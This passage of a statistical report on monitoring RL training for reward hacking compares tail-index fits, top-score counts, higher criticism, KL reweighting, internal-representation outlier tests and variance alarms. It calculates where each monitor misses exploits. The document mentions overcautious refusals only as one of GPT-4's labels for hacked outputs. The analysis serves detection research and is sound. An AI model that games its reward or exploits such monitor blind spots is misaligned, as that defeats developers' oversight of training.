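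The logit does not help with a judge that gives perfect scores, because the logit of exactly 1 is infinite. If a rubric judge gives the full score to 10% of outputs, the 95th percentile is 1, and no scores lie above it. Whole-number scores also cause a problem for the goodness-of-fit gate, because, as Belzile and Davison point out, the standard tables for the Anderson–Darling test apply only to unrounded data.

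### Choosing among thresholds

On the logit scale, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th percentile, one pair (Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B) passed the first four gates and both criteria, with a difference in ξ of 0.139. No pair passed at any other threshold. Someone who looked only at the 97th percentile could have reported a positive result.

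The result depended on a ξ estimate of +0.008 for Qwen, the only positive value across the thresholds scanned for that model. Qwen's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.168. The stability gate rejected the pair because Qwen's ξ at the 95th and 99th percentiles differed by more than 0.05 from its value at the 97th.

Models with perfectly stable tails can often fail that gate through sampling error alone. Suppose two such models each have a ξ of zero and are scored on 30,000 prompts, so that the three thresholds leave about 1,500, 900 and 300 exceedances per model. A calculation from the standard errors above suggests that at least one of the two would fail in about half of all comparisons. A failure shows that an estimate is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the models have the same tail.

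Zhou reported the final comparison at the 99th percentile and discloses choosing this threshold after seeing the data. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B were the only pair to pass the gates for equal means and equal tail magnitude. Their difference in ξ was 0.095, with overlapping intervals. But 1% of 30,000 leaves only 300 exceedances, below the protocol's own minimum of 500, and with 300 the test can reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more. The study therefore found no difference in tail shape, but could have missed a smaller one.

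Experts in extreme values do not agree on how to choose the threshold either. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures and consider none entirely satisfactory. They applied many of these procedures to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua. Fourteen procedures that use the generalized Pareto distribution gave values of ξ from 0.07 to 0.24, with between 34 and 663 exceedances. Procedures based mostly on the Hill estimator gave values from 0.20 to 0.51. Most distributions change gradually from their middle to their tail, so there is often no correct threshold.

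A study of judge scores shows how much can depend on the choice. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, had language models rate the severity of factual errors by 21 other models on a scale from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. Wang described each model's errors by the slope b of a line borrowed from earthquake research:

log₁₀(number of errors of severity m or more) = a − b × m

A small b means that severe errors are relatively common. In generalized Pareto terms, fitting this line sets ξ to zero and estimates the scale, σ = 0.434/b. By "heavy" tails, Wang means only that they fall more slowly than an exponential tail over the available range, and acknowledges that a bounded scale can't support a claim about extremes.

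When the threshold was chosen separately for each model, the rank correlation between model size and slope was −0.56. When every model had the same threshold of 1.5, it was +0.84. Wang argues that both correlations are real, because larger models make fewer small errors but a larger share of their remaining errors are severe. Even so, the choice of threshold would reverse the conclusion of a reader who saw only one of the correlations.

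Using a separate threshold for each model also makes the models harder to compare. The procedure chose the lowest threshold, 0.5, only for the two models with the smallest slopes. For the other 19, it chose 2.0 or higher, so those fits use only the top few severity levels. Merging the nine levels into five, the most that a judge scoring from 1 to 5 can distinguish, produced a ranking with a rank correlation of only 0.16 with the original.

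The threshold must also change as the policy changes during training. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), which uses generalized Pareto fits to estimate a policy's average loss in the worst cases, treats manual selection as impractical because the threshold has to be chosen repeatedly. Using a fixed percentile automates the choice, but the score at that percentile changes when an exploit spreads.

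### An exploit cluster under the same gates

On real data, Zhou's protocol has only rejected differences, and nobody has yet shown that its gates would accept a real difference in tail shape. The study covers one dataset and four models, and the scores measured toxicity after training, not reward during it. The protocol could be tested on the runs in which Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to exploit a reward model and the policy's rewards developed a heavier upper tail.

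Results from the protocol's second scorer hint at what would happen with an exploit. Zhou scored the same completions by how improbable their words were under another language model, a measure with no upper limit. The goodness-of-fit gate rejected every model at every threshold tested. The highest-scoring completions included web-page code, leftover end markers and stilted instructions. Zhou concludes that the tail mixed different kinds of text, which a single generalized Pareto distribution can't describe.

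An exploit cluster is also a mixture of this kind, and the next table shows its effect in the running example. For simplicity, the fit matches the mean and variance of the excesses instead of maximizing the likelihood. Matching them gives ξ = ½(1 − mean²/variance). All values were calculated for this report, not taken from published work.

| Exploit share | 95th percentile | ξ above the 95th percentile | Mean of the top tenth |
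|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.64 | −0.13 | 1.75 |
| 1% | 1.74 | 0.15 | 2.02 |
| 5% | 2.62 | −0.80 | 3.02 |

As with the Hill estimator, the estimate of ξ rises while the threshold is below the cluster and falls once the threshold is inside it. The threshold is the 95th percentile of scores, so it moves as the exploit spreads. By the time the exploit's share reaches 5%, the threshold is inside the cluster and ξ is far below its starting value. A monitor that flags only increases in ξ could therefore miss an exploit that spreads from almost nothing to 5% between two checks.

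The estimate also depends on the threshold when the share of exploits is held at 1%. It is 0.16 at the 93rd percentile, 0.15 at the 95th, 0.07 at the 97th and −0.47 at the 99th. The estimate changes by more than 0.05 between the 95th and 97th percentiles, so the stability gate would reject it. Without exploits, the estimates at those two thresholds differ by only 0.02, and the gate would accept them if the sample were large enough.

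A developer who uses the protocol as an alarm would therefore discard the exploit as a false positive. The scores should fail the gates in this case, because a bump in the scores has no single tail index. For monitoring, it makes more sense to treat a failed gate as a finding. If the reference scores pass the fit and stability checks and a later sample of the same size fails them, the upper tail has changed. Such a failure can also have harmless causes, such as a new group of correct answers.

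### The mean of the top tenth

TVaR, the measure of tail magnitude in the second gate, is much easier to estimate than ξ. The developer sorts the scores and averages the highest tenth, without searching for a threshold or assuming a tail shape. Zhou's study used TVaR for the most toxic outputs, and the same calculation applied to rewards covers the highest-scoring ones.

In the running example, the top tenth of a step without exploits contains 51 scores and has a mean of 1.75, with a standard error of about 0.085. An exploit share of 1% raises this mean to 2.02, an increase of about three standard errors, while the overall mean rises by only 0.9 standard errors. If the developer knows the top-tenth mean for ordinary scores, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the exploit in about 80% of single steps, compared with 25% for the test on the overall mean. Detecting the accompanying change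 in ξ with the same power would take roughly eight steps for each of the two estimates. Unlike ξ, the top-tenth mean also keeps rising as the exploit spreads.

The mean of the top tenth of scores does not cleanly separate an exploit from general improvement. If every output scored 0.26 higher, this mean would rise by as much as it does with a 1% exploit share. Subtracting the overall mean removes a uniform improvement and leaves a rise of 0.22 for the exploit, but an improvement on only some prompts would still look like an exploit. If more than a tenth of the outputs already receive a judge's maximum score, the mean of the top tenth can't rise further.

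Zhou recommends reporting the mean, tail magnitude and tail index (ξ) together, and notes that ξ adds little when all three change together. In the toxicity data, the simpler measures were enough to distinguish Mistral-Nemo from the other models, since its mean and TVaR were 2.3 to 2.8 times as large as theirs on the original scale.

Neither TVaR nor ξ measures whether high-scoring outputs are good. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistic that does, which is the average true quality of the highest-ranked outputs minus the average for all outputs. The scores affect it only through their order, so converting them to logits would not change it. In one test, a reward model ranked answers to math problems without being given the questions, and its top 1% were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than the average answer. When it was given the questions, the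 top 1% were correct 5.4 points more often than average.

The drawback is that the method requires knowing the true quality, which a developer relying on a grader usually doesn't. Gui and colleagues also prove that no method in this family can use a finite sample to rule out a harmful tail too rare for a sample of that size to reveal. If an exploit appears in one output in 10,000, about 95% of batches of 512 scores will contain no examples of it.

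## Comparing the policy's scores with the reference policy's scores

Most of the tests so far estimate the distribution of ordinary scores from the policy's own scores. A developer can avoid this by scoring the reference policy's responses to the training prompts before training starts and comparing each later batch of the policy's scores with those.

### Counting scores above a high threshold

The simplest comparison uses a threshold that very few reference scores exceed. In the running example, one ordinary score in 741 is above 3, which is an average of 0.69 per batch. An exploit share of 1% would produce about five per batch. Without an exploit, the probability of five or more scores above 3 in a batch is about 0.0007.

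The next table shows how the choice of cutoff affects the test. Its figures, like all those for the running example below, are calculations, not published results.

| Alarm when the number of scores above 3 reaches | False-alarm rate per test | Detection at 0.5% share | Detection at 1% share | Detection at 2% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3% | 54% | 87% | 99% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 32% | 73% | 98% |
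| 5 | 0.07% | 16% | 56% | 95% |

These false-alarm rates assume that the developer knows exactly how often ordinary scores exceed 3. Estimating that frequency from a finite reference sample weakens the evidence. If 14 of 10,000 reference scores and 5 of 512 policy scores are above 3, an exact test on the two counts gives a p-value of about 0.002 instead of 0.0007. If the reference sample is a single batch of 512 with no scores above 3, the p-value is 1/2⁵, or about 0.03, because each of the five high scores could equally well have fallen in either batch. A large reference sample is worth generating, since the developer needs to do so only once per run.

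Both samples should also come from the same prompts. Otherwise, a batch of easier prompts could raise the count by itself.

### Tests that compare whole distributions

Standard software includes two better-known methods for comparing samples, but both respond mainly to the bulk of the scores. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* uses the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions. In the running example, this gap is 0.95 times the exploit share and occurs at a score of 2. At a share of 1%, the gap is 0.0095, but a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects only when the gap reaches 0.054. The test therefore detects the exploit in about 9% of batches, only slightly above its false-alarm rate. The share must reach 5% to 6% for the test to detect the exploit in 80% of batches.

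A *rank test*, such as the Mann–Whitney test, estimates how often a random policy score is higher than a random reference score. Without an exploit, this happens 50% of the time. If 1% of the policy's responses use the exploit, it happens 50.5% of the time, and the standard error for 512 scores is 1.3 percentage points. The test then detects the exploit in about 10% of batches. To detect it in 80% of batches, the test needs 6.4% of responses to use the exploit. The test ignores how far a score lies above the others, so an exploit that scores 40 adds no more evidence than one that scores 5.

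Both tests are very sensitive to a small general improvement. If every score rises by half a standard deviation, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is 0.20, and a random policy score is higher than a random reference score 64% of the time. Either test would flag nearly every batch.

### Higher criticism

Counting exceedances works well with the right threshold, but the developer doesn't know in advance where an exploit will score. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) presents a test that tries every threshold. Its name and basic idea come from a story by the statistician John Tukey, in which a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior researcher points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

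To apply the test to rewards, convert each score into a p-value, the probability that an ordinary score is at least as high. Then sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ …, and calculate

HC = maximum over i ≤ n/2 of √n × (i/n − pᵢ) / √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

The i-th term uses the i-th highest score as a threshold. It is the number of scores at or above this threshold minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation of the count. If the fifth-highest of 512 scores is 3, its term is (5 − 0.69)/0.83, or about 5.2.

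Testing many thresholds makes a false alarm more likely, so the critical value has to be higher than for a count at a single threshold. Donoho and Jin's later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, gives critical values from 100,000 simulations. For 1,000 values, the statistic must exceed 4.77 for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and about 30 for a rate of 0.1%, because a single tiny p-value can produce a very large term.

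Donoho and Jin therefore recommend a variant, HC⁺, that skips thresholds with p-values of 1/n or less. Its critical values are 3.17 and 5.03. With 512 scores, HC⁺ uses only thresholds below about 2.89. Exploits that score above 2.89 still count, because they also exceed the lower thresholds. When exploits make up 1% of the scores, the average excess at 2.89 is 4.4 standard deviations.

Higher criticism is computed from p-values, so the scores don't have to be normally distributed. The review describes a method from disease surveillance that can be applied directly to get these p-values from the reference scores. If d of T reference scores are higher than a policy score, that score's p-value is (d + 1)/(T + 1). Cai and Wu (2012) proved in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* that higher criticism remains optimal in large samples for a broad class of non-normal mixtures.

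### The detection boundary

"Optimal" here refers to a limit on what any test can detect. To state it, write the exploit share and the average exploit score in terms of the sample size:

ε = n^(−a) and μ = √(2ρ ln n)

A larger a means rarer exploits, and a larger ρ means higher exploit scores. For a between 1/2 and 1, detection is possible in large samples only if ρ is above the *detection boundary*:

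- ρ* = a − 1/2 for a up to 3/4
- ρ* = (1 − √(1 − a))² for a above 3/4

Below the boundary, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of even the best possible test add up to almost 1, as they would for random guessing. Above it, both rates can approach zero. The likelihood-ratio test achieves this if the developer knows the exploit share and the average exploit score, but higher criticism does so without requiring either value.

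The following table gives the boundary for 512 scores. These values are rough approximations because the result is exact only in the limit of very large samples.

| Exploit share | Expected exploits among 512 | a | Average exploit score at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.195% | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 0.5% | 3 | 0.85 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.74 | 1.7 |
| 2% | 10 | 0.63 | 1.3 |

The running example, with an average exploit score of 4, lies far inside the detectable region at each of these shares. Donoho and Jin designed the test for ρ between 0 and 1, where the unusual values are rare and too weak to stand out individually. The example's ρ is 1.28, and its exploits usually score higher than the highest of 512 ordinary scores.

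An even simpler test, which raises an alarm if the highest score exceeds 3.72, is therefore enough. It has a false-alarm rate of 5% and detects a 1% share in 96% of batches. However, only one ordinary score in 10,000 exceeds 3.72, so 10,000 reference scores would include about one example. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.07% would require a threshold of about 4.7, which one ordinary score in 730,000 exceeds. Counting several scores above 3 has less power in theory, but depends less on the least-known part of the distribution.

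Higher criticism is more useful for weaker exploits in large samples. Donoho and Jin simulated samples of a million values, with 1,000 in each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2.04. In 100 repetitions, the test statistic clearly separated these samples from samples with no unusual values.

In their theory, when ρ is below 1/4, as it is here, the best threshold for detecting the unusual values is twice the average score of those values. Above the average, 2.04, there are about 500 unusual values and roughly 20,700 ordinary ones, an excess of 3.5 standard deviations. Above twice the average, 4.08, there are only 21 unusual values and 22 ordinary ones, but the excess is larger, at 4.4 standard deviations.

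All of these results assume independent scores. The review notes that applying higher criticism directly can be unsatisfactory when values are strongly correlated, as scores for the same prompt are. If 30% of the variance lies between prompts, one ordinary output scoring above 3 raises the chance that each of the 15 other outputs to that prompt also will, from 0.13% to about 1.8%. Five scores above 3 on one prompt are therefore weaker evidence than five on different prompts. Counting the prompts with at least one such score reduces the problem but hides an exploit that works on only one prompt.

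### When an honest improvement looks like an exploit

The main objection to comparing the policy's scores with the reference policy's is that training is supposed to raise the policy's scores. Suppose the policy improves without exploiting the reward model, and every score rises by half a standard deviation. The expected number of scores above 3 rises from 0.69 to about 3.2, which an exploit share of about 0.6% would also produce. If scores rise by a full standard deviation, the expected number is 11.6, more than twice the number for a 1% exploit share.

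| Test on one batch of 512 | Alarm with no change | Alarm at 1% exploit share | Alarm after honest improvement of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score above 3.72 | 5% | 96% | 28% |
| At least three scores above 3 | 3.3% | 87% | 62% |
| At least five scores above 3 | 0.07% | 56% | 22% |
| Mean of the top tenth | 5% | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Mean of all scores | 5% | 25% | Nearly 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 5% | 9% | Nearly 100% |
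| Rank test | 5% | 10% | Nearly 100% |

Tests on the highest scores are the least affected, but they still produce false alarms far more often than intended. A count of five or more should occur by chance in about one in 1,400 batches, but it would occur in about one in five batches.

Subtracting the rise in the average score before counting corrects only for an improvement that raises every score by the same amount. The same limitation applies to the mean of the top tenth. A better baseline would show how successful training changes the whole distribution of ordinary scores.

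### Reweighting the reference scores

Theory provides such a baseline for training with a KL penalty. The best possible policy multiplies the probability of each output under the reference policy by a factor that depends only on its score:

new probability = reference probability × exp(score/β) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(score/β) over the reference policy's outputs, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Reweighting the reference scores this way predicts the optimal policy's scores without any training.

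*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting the formula into the training objective gives

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy) = β ln Z − β × KL(policy ‖ optimal policy)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term can't be negative and is zero only when the policy equals the optimal one, so the objective is highest there. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

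For two normal groups, this gives the shifts that Faria and Smith derived. In the running example, reweighting raises both groups' means by 1/β and multiplies the odds of an exploit by exp(4/β). In the next table, the reference policy's exploit share is 0.01%.

| 1/β | Mean of ordinary scores | Factor for the odds of an exploit | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
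| 1 | 1 | 55 | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 403 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 2,981 | 23% |
| 3 | 3 | 162,755 | 94% |

As 1/β increases, ordinary scores shift smoothly, but the share of outputs that are exploits rises abruptly. Between 1/β = 1 and 1/β = 2, the mean ordinary score rises by one standard deviation, while the exploit share rises from 0.5% to almost 25%.

A monitor can use this difference as follows:

1. Give each reference score a weight of exp(λ × score), starting with λ = 0.
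2. Raise λ until the weighted median of the reference scores equals the median of the policy's scores. The median is a better target than the mean because a few exploits hardly move it.
3. Find the threshold that only one in 741 of the weighted reference scores exceeds.
4. Count the policy's scores above this new threshold.

If genuine improvement has raised the policy's ordinary scores by 0.5, λ is 0.5 and the threshold moves from 3 to 3.5. The expected number of exceedances is again 0.69, so the false-alarm rate returns to its intended level. If 1% of the outputs are also exploits with an average score of 4, three or more scores exceed the new threshold in about 79% of batches. Detection is less reliable than when ordinary scores had not changed, when the figure was 87%, because ordinary scores are now closer to those of the exploits.

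The developer should calculate the weights separately for each prompt, because training changes the answers to a prompt but not how often the prompt appears in the batch. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with an average score of 2, and half are hard, with an average of −2. Reweighting the pooled scores with λ = 0.5 would predict that 88% of outputs come from easy prompts, although the true share is still 50%.

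### Where the reweighted reference fails

The formula describes the optimal policy, and real policies can be far from it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the best policy in a restricted set is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the optimal distribution, but that divergence may still be large. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows that a policy's shortfall on the objective is exactly β times its KL divergence from the optimum, so when β is small, even a large divergence reduces the objective only slightly. At DeepSeek's β of 0.001, a divergence of 10 nats lowers the objective by only 0.01 reward points.

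DeepSeek's β would also make λ equal to 1,000, which would concentrate the prediction on the highest reference score. The procedure above therefore chooses λ to match the policy's actual progress, but the rest of the distribution may still not match. If a real improvement of 0.5 also widens the standard deviation of ordinary scores from 1 to 1.2, about 3.2 scores on average will exceed the threshold of 3.5, and the original problem returns.

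The reference sample also has too few high scores to estimate the threshold reliably. With 10,000 reference scores and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 3.5, and the estimate depends on only two or three high scores. At λ = 1, the threshold is 4, and the sample probably contains no score that high. Extending the tail with a fitted curve would reintroduce the uncertainty of tail-index fits.

The sample can also miss rare exploits. If the reference policy exploits the grader in 0.01% of outputs, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no exploits, in which case the reweighted sample predicts no cluster at any λ. The forecast is poor even if the sample contains one exploit. An exploit with a score of 4 would account for about 4% of the total weight at λ = 2, but the true share of exploits at the optimum is 23%. Most of the missing weight belongs to exploits with scores near 6, which are too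 rare to appear in the sample.

The test detects exploits better when the reference sample contains none, because any exploit in the policy's outputs is then an excess over the prediction. If the sample contains exploits, reweighting increases their weight in the prediction. A policy that had reached the optimum would then match the prediction exactly, including its exploit cluster, and the test would raise no alarm. The developer should therefore read the highest-scoring reference outputs before training and remove any exploits from the baseline.

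Reweighting also can't separate an exploit from an equally rare skill that earns the same score, because both follow the same table.

### Outliers in the reward model's internal representation

A reward model reduces everything it has computed about an output to a single score. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of reward hacking that tracking outputs is not enough, because a policy can exploit a rare feature with little effect on the overall KL penalty. They review methods that instead examine the internal states of the policy or the reward model. Some of these methods compare the policy with the reference policy, and the most developed of those uses a special reward model called InfoRM.

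InfoRM uses an encoder to turn each prompt and output into a list of typically 128 or 256 numbers, and a small second network to calculate the score from that list. The training objective favors lists that predict human preferences and penalizes any other information they carry about the text. This constraint, called an *information bottleneck*, is meant to discard features such as length that an ordinary reward model may reward by mistake.

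Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *InfoRM* (2024), noticed that after reinforcement learning, hacked outputs tended to lie far from the reference policy's outputs in this internal representation. They measured the effect with the *Cluster Separation Index* (CSI):

1. Group the policy's outputs into clusters with the algorithm DBSCAN, which doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.
2. Find the center of each cluster and its distance to the nearest reference output.
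3. Multiply each distance by the number of outputs in the cluster, and add up the results.

If 500 outputs form a cluster at a distance of 0.1 and 12 others form a cluster at a distance of 5, the CSI is 500 × 0.1 + 12 × 5 = 110. The smaller cluster contributes 60 of the 110.

In one run against an ordinary reward model, the CSI on the Anthropic-Helpful dataset jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. On all 16 datasets tested, the jumps coincided with outliers appearing. Miao, Zhang and colleagues proposed stopping training when the CSI changes by more than ten times the average of its earlier changes. They acknowledge that the method has some latency and requires running the policy on test datasets.

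The CSI has no fixed scale. Doubling the number of outputs roughly doubles it, and no theory gives its expected value without hacking.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced it with a statistical test of each output. The test uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a point lies from the center of a distribution relative to the spread in each direction. For an output with the internal representation z, the squared distance is

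D² = (z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m)

Here m is the mean of the reference outputs' representations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes their spread in each direction and the correlations between directions. If the reference representations follow a multivariate normal distribution with d dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. An output's p-value is the probability that a variable with this distribution is at least as large as the output's D². With 128 dimensions, D² averages 128 for reference outputs, and the p-value falls below 0.01 when D² exceeds about 168.

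The *Mahalanobis Outlier Probability* (MOP) is the share of the policy's outputs with a p-value below 0.01. If the assumptions hold and the policy's representations haven't changed, it should be 1%, or about 5 of 512 outputs.

Miao, Ding and colleagues tested the approach on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used GPT-4 to identify hacked outputs and compared these with the outliers on 15 datasets. For every model and dataset, the hacked outputs had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the same trained policy's normal outputs, which stayed close to the reference outputs. With an ordinary reward model, MOP was low early in training and rose sharply later.

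Stopping training according to MOP also gave a better policy than either training to the end with the ordinary reward model or adding a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the answers in these comparisons, which covered Llama2-7B on two datasets.

In another experiment, Miao, Ding and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance to the training objective as a penalty. MOP stayed low, but this is weak evidence that the penalty prevented hacking, because training directly discouraged the distances that MOP measures. Better evidence comes from GPT-4, which identified fewer hacked outputs and usually preferred the resulting policy's answers.

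### What the internal representation adds to the scores

When a rubric judge gives both a good answer and an exploit the maximum score of 1, no test on scores can separate them, but a test on distances between internal representations still can if the two answers are represented differently. InfoRM can monitor a policy that trains against a different reward model, as in the runs where MOP rose, so the monitor doesn't depend on the scores that the policy has learned to raise.

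*IR³* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. It collects answers to the same prompts from a trained model and a baseline model, reconstructs the reward that would explain the differences, and breaks that reward into separate internal features. These features identified hacked outputs with more than 90% precision and outperformed thresholds on proxy measures.

But using all dimensions at once can weaken the test. Suppose an exploit differs from ordinary outputs by four standard deviations in only one of 128 directions. Its D² averages 144 instead of 128, still below the cutoff of 168, so the test flags only about 9% of such exploits. A test on that direction alone, with the same 1% false-alarm rate, would flag about 95%. The 128-dimension test would flag half of them only if the difference were about 6.3 standard deviations. These calculations leave out an additional mapping that Miao, Ding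 and colleagues apply to make hacked outputs stand out more.

The cutoff of 0.01 is also loose for rare exploits. Even if the test flagged every exploit, an exploit in 1% of outputs would raise the expected number of flagged outputs in a batch of 512 only from 5 to 10. A test on this count with a false-alarm rate of about 4% would detect the exploit in 57% of batches. With a cutoff of 0.001, if the test still flagged every exploit, the expected number would rise from 0.5 to 5.6, a much clearer difference.

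A real improvement can also look like an exploit here, because MOP measures how unusual an output is compared with the reference outputs, not how bad it is. If training moved all outputs by half a standard deviation in each of the 128 directions, MOP would rise from 1% to about 33% without any exploit. This did not happen in the published experiments because normal outputs stayed near the reference outputs, but it could happen in longer training runs that teach the policy new skills.

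### The normal distribution and the GPT-4 labels

The expected MOP of 1% depends on the reference representations being close to normally distributed. Miao, Ding and colleagues enforce this with a filter that keeps only samples within a high-probability region around the center. Removing the outermost reference outputs shrinks the estimated spread, so new outputs from the same reference policy would exceed the cutoff more than 1% of the time, especially if the unfiltered distribution has long tails.

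The size of the reference sample matters for the same reason. A covariance matrix with 128 dimensions contains 8,256 separate values. If the developer estimates it from only 512 reference outputs, the average D² of new ordinary outputs is about 172 instead of 128, and the test flags more than half of them. With 10,000 reference outputs, it flags about 1.4%. A developer can check for both problems by calculating MOP on reference outputs that were not used to estimate the mean and covariance. The resulting value, such as 3%, is the baseline for MOP during training.

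MOP also depends on the choice of distance and reward model. On Llama2-7B, hacked and normal outputs overlapped heavily in Euclidean distance, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all outputs. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to hacked outputs. Using MOP therefore requires training a second reward model with an information bottleneck, unless the developer already uses such a model.

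*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) avoids the normality assumption by training a detector. One policy searches for exploits in a fixed reward model while the detector learns to recognize them from the reward model's internal representations. This method also covers exploits missing from the reference sample, but only if the policy finds them.

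*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), by members of the same group as the MOP study, measures how much the total size of the policy's internal values falls across its last layer. This energy loss grew during training in every model tested, and an excessive rise often coincided with reward hacking.

The evidence for CSI, MOP and energy loss depends on GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 marked an output as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution or strayed far from the question. According to the energy-loss study, humans agreed with these labels more than 95% of the time, but this agreement doesn't show that the tests can detect other kinds of failure. For example, a fluent, relevant answer with a false claim that the reward model prefers would count as normal under these criteria, so the evaluation would treat it as a false alarm if MOP flagged it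 and as correctly classified if MOP missed it.

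## Tracking the spread of scores within each prompt

A comparison with the reference policy requires a stored set of reference scores and can raise a false alarm when the policy genuinely improves. The *within-prompt spread* needs no reference sample. It is the standard deviation of the scores for one prompt's outputs in a training step, typically 8 or 16 outputs under GRPO. If some of these outputs use an exploit and the others don't, their scores move apart and the spread increases.

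### Why outputs to one prompt are comparable

Prompt difficulty is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it cancels out when one output's score is subtracted from another's. GRPO relies on this when it computes an output's advantage as its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

A change in the mix of prompts can change the variance of a pooled batch even when the variance within each prompt stays the same, because the pooled variance also includes the differences between prompts. In the earlier example of 16 easy and 16 hard prompts whose averages lie 4 points apart, the pooled variance is 5, although the variance within every prompt is 1.

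A uniform improvement in scores also leaves the within-prompt spread unchanged, but it can set off an alarm that counts high scores. If every score in the running example rises by half a standard deviation, an alarm that triggers at three scores above 3 goes off in 62% of batches.

A monitor has to calculate the spread from the raw scores. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so the advantages of any group with unequal scores have a standard deviation of exactly 1, with or without an exploit.

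### The spread rises and then falls

Let B equal 1 if an output is an exploit and 0 otherwise, and let exploits score Δ points more than ordinary outputs on average. A score is then Δ × B plus ordinary variation with a variance of 1. If a share ε of the outputs to this prompt are exploits, B has a variance of ε(1 − ε), and therefore

variance of the scores = 1 + ε(1 − ε)Δ²

The next table gives the values for the running example, where Δ is 4. These figures, like all others for the example, are calculations.

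| Exploit share for the prompt | Mean score | Variance | Within-prompt spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 1.76 | 1.33 |
| 15% | 0.60 | 3.04 | 1.74 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 5.00 | 2.24 |
| 85% | 3.40 | 3.04 | 1.74 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The spread peaks when half the outputs use the exploit, then falls back to its starting value as the rest come to use it. A low spread can therefore mean that none of the outputs use the exploit or that all of them do. The mean score distinguishes the two cases, but only if the developer has earlier scores for the same prompt as a reference.

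The variance grows fastest at the beginning, which helps early detection. A single group of 16 is too small to reveal a 1% share of exploits, since 85% of groups that size contain none. Averaging the variance over the 32 prompts of a step works better. Without exploits, chance raises this average by more than 11% in one step out of 20. A 1% share of exploits raises it by 16%, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects that in about 68% of steps if the normal variance is known. The corresponding detection rates were 25% for the overall mean and 80% for the mean of the top tenth.

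This calculation assumes that the exploit is equally common for every prompt. If it instead works on only a tenth of the prompts, and every output to those prompts uses it, the average within-prompt variance stays at 1 while the pooled variance rises to 2.44. If only half the outputs to those prompts used it, the average within-prompt variance would be 1.4, and the affected prompts could be identified individually by their high variances. A group of 16 ordinary scores has a variance above 2.5 about once in a thousand groups. A group in which half the outputs use the exploit exceeds that value almost every time, and a group with a single exploit does so about one time in five.

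### rlwatch's variance rule

Alongside its dip test, rlwatch checks the variance of all scores in a step. It sets a baseline from the first 20 steps after the warm-up and then freezes it. A variance above 3 times the baseline triggers a warning, and one above 6 times triggers a critical alarm.

In the running example, the baseline is 1, and the variance reaches 3 when ε(1 − ε) = 1/8, at an exploit share of 14.6%. That is earlier than the dip test, which usually needs an exploit share of about a third, but much later than the tests on high scores. The critical alarm can't go off, because the true variance never exceeds 5 and sampling error is too small to raise the reading to 6. At half exploitation, the variance of 512 scores has a standard error of about 0.19, so a reading of 6 would be more than five standard errors too high.

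The largest possible variance is 1 + Δ²/4, where Δ is the gap between exploit scores and ordinary scores in standard deviations. Exploits can therefore trigger the warning only if they score at least 2.8 standard deviations above ordinary outputs, and the critical alarm only if they score at least 4.5 above.

The warning also stops when the exploit's share passes 85.4%, because the variance falls below 3 again. If the odds of an exploit doubled at every step, the share would rise from 14.6% to 85.4% in about five steps. After that, a developer who looked only at the warning's current state would see no sign of a problem.

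An exploit already present during the baseline steps raises the baseline variance and makes the warning harder to trigger. At a share of 4.4%, the baseline is 1.67, so the warning threshold of three times the baseline equals the maximum variance of 5. If the starting share is any larger, the warning cannot trigger at any point in the run. Differences between prompts also raise the baseline. With the easy and hard prompts above, the baseline is 5, and an exploit that adds 4 points to any output can raise the variance to at most 9, or 1.8 times the baseline.

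The documentation suggests a higher multiplier for graders that give only 0 or 1, since the variance of their scores can jump for ordinary reasons. That variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. If the policy solves 2% of the problems during the baseline steps, real progress to about 6% triggers the warning, and progress to about 14% triggers the critical alarm. If it solves more than about 9% at the start, no later change can trigger either alert.

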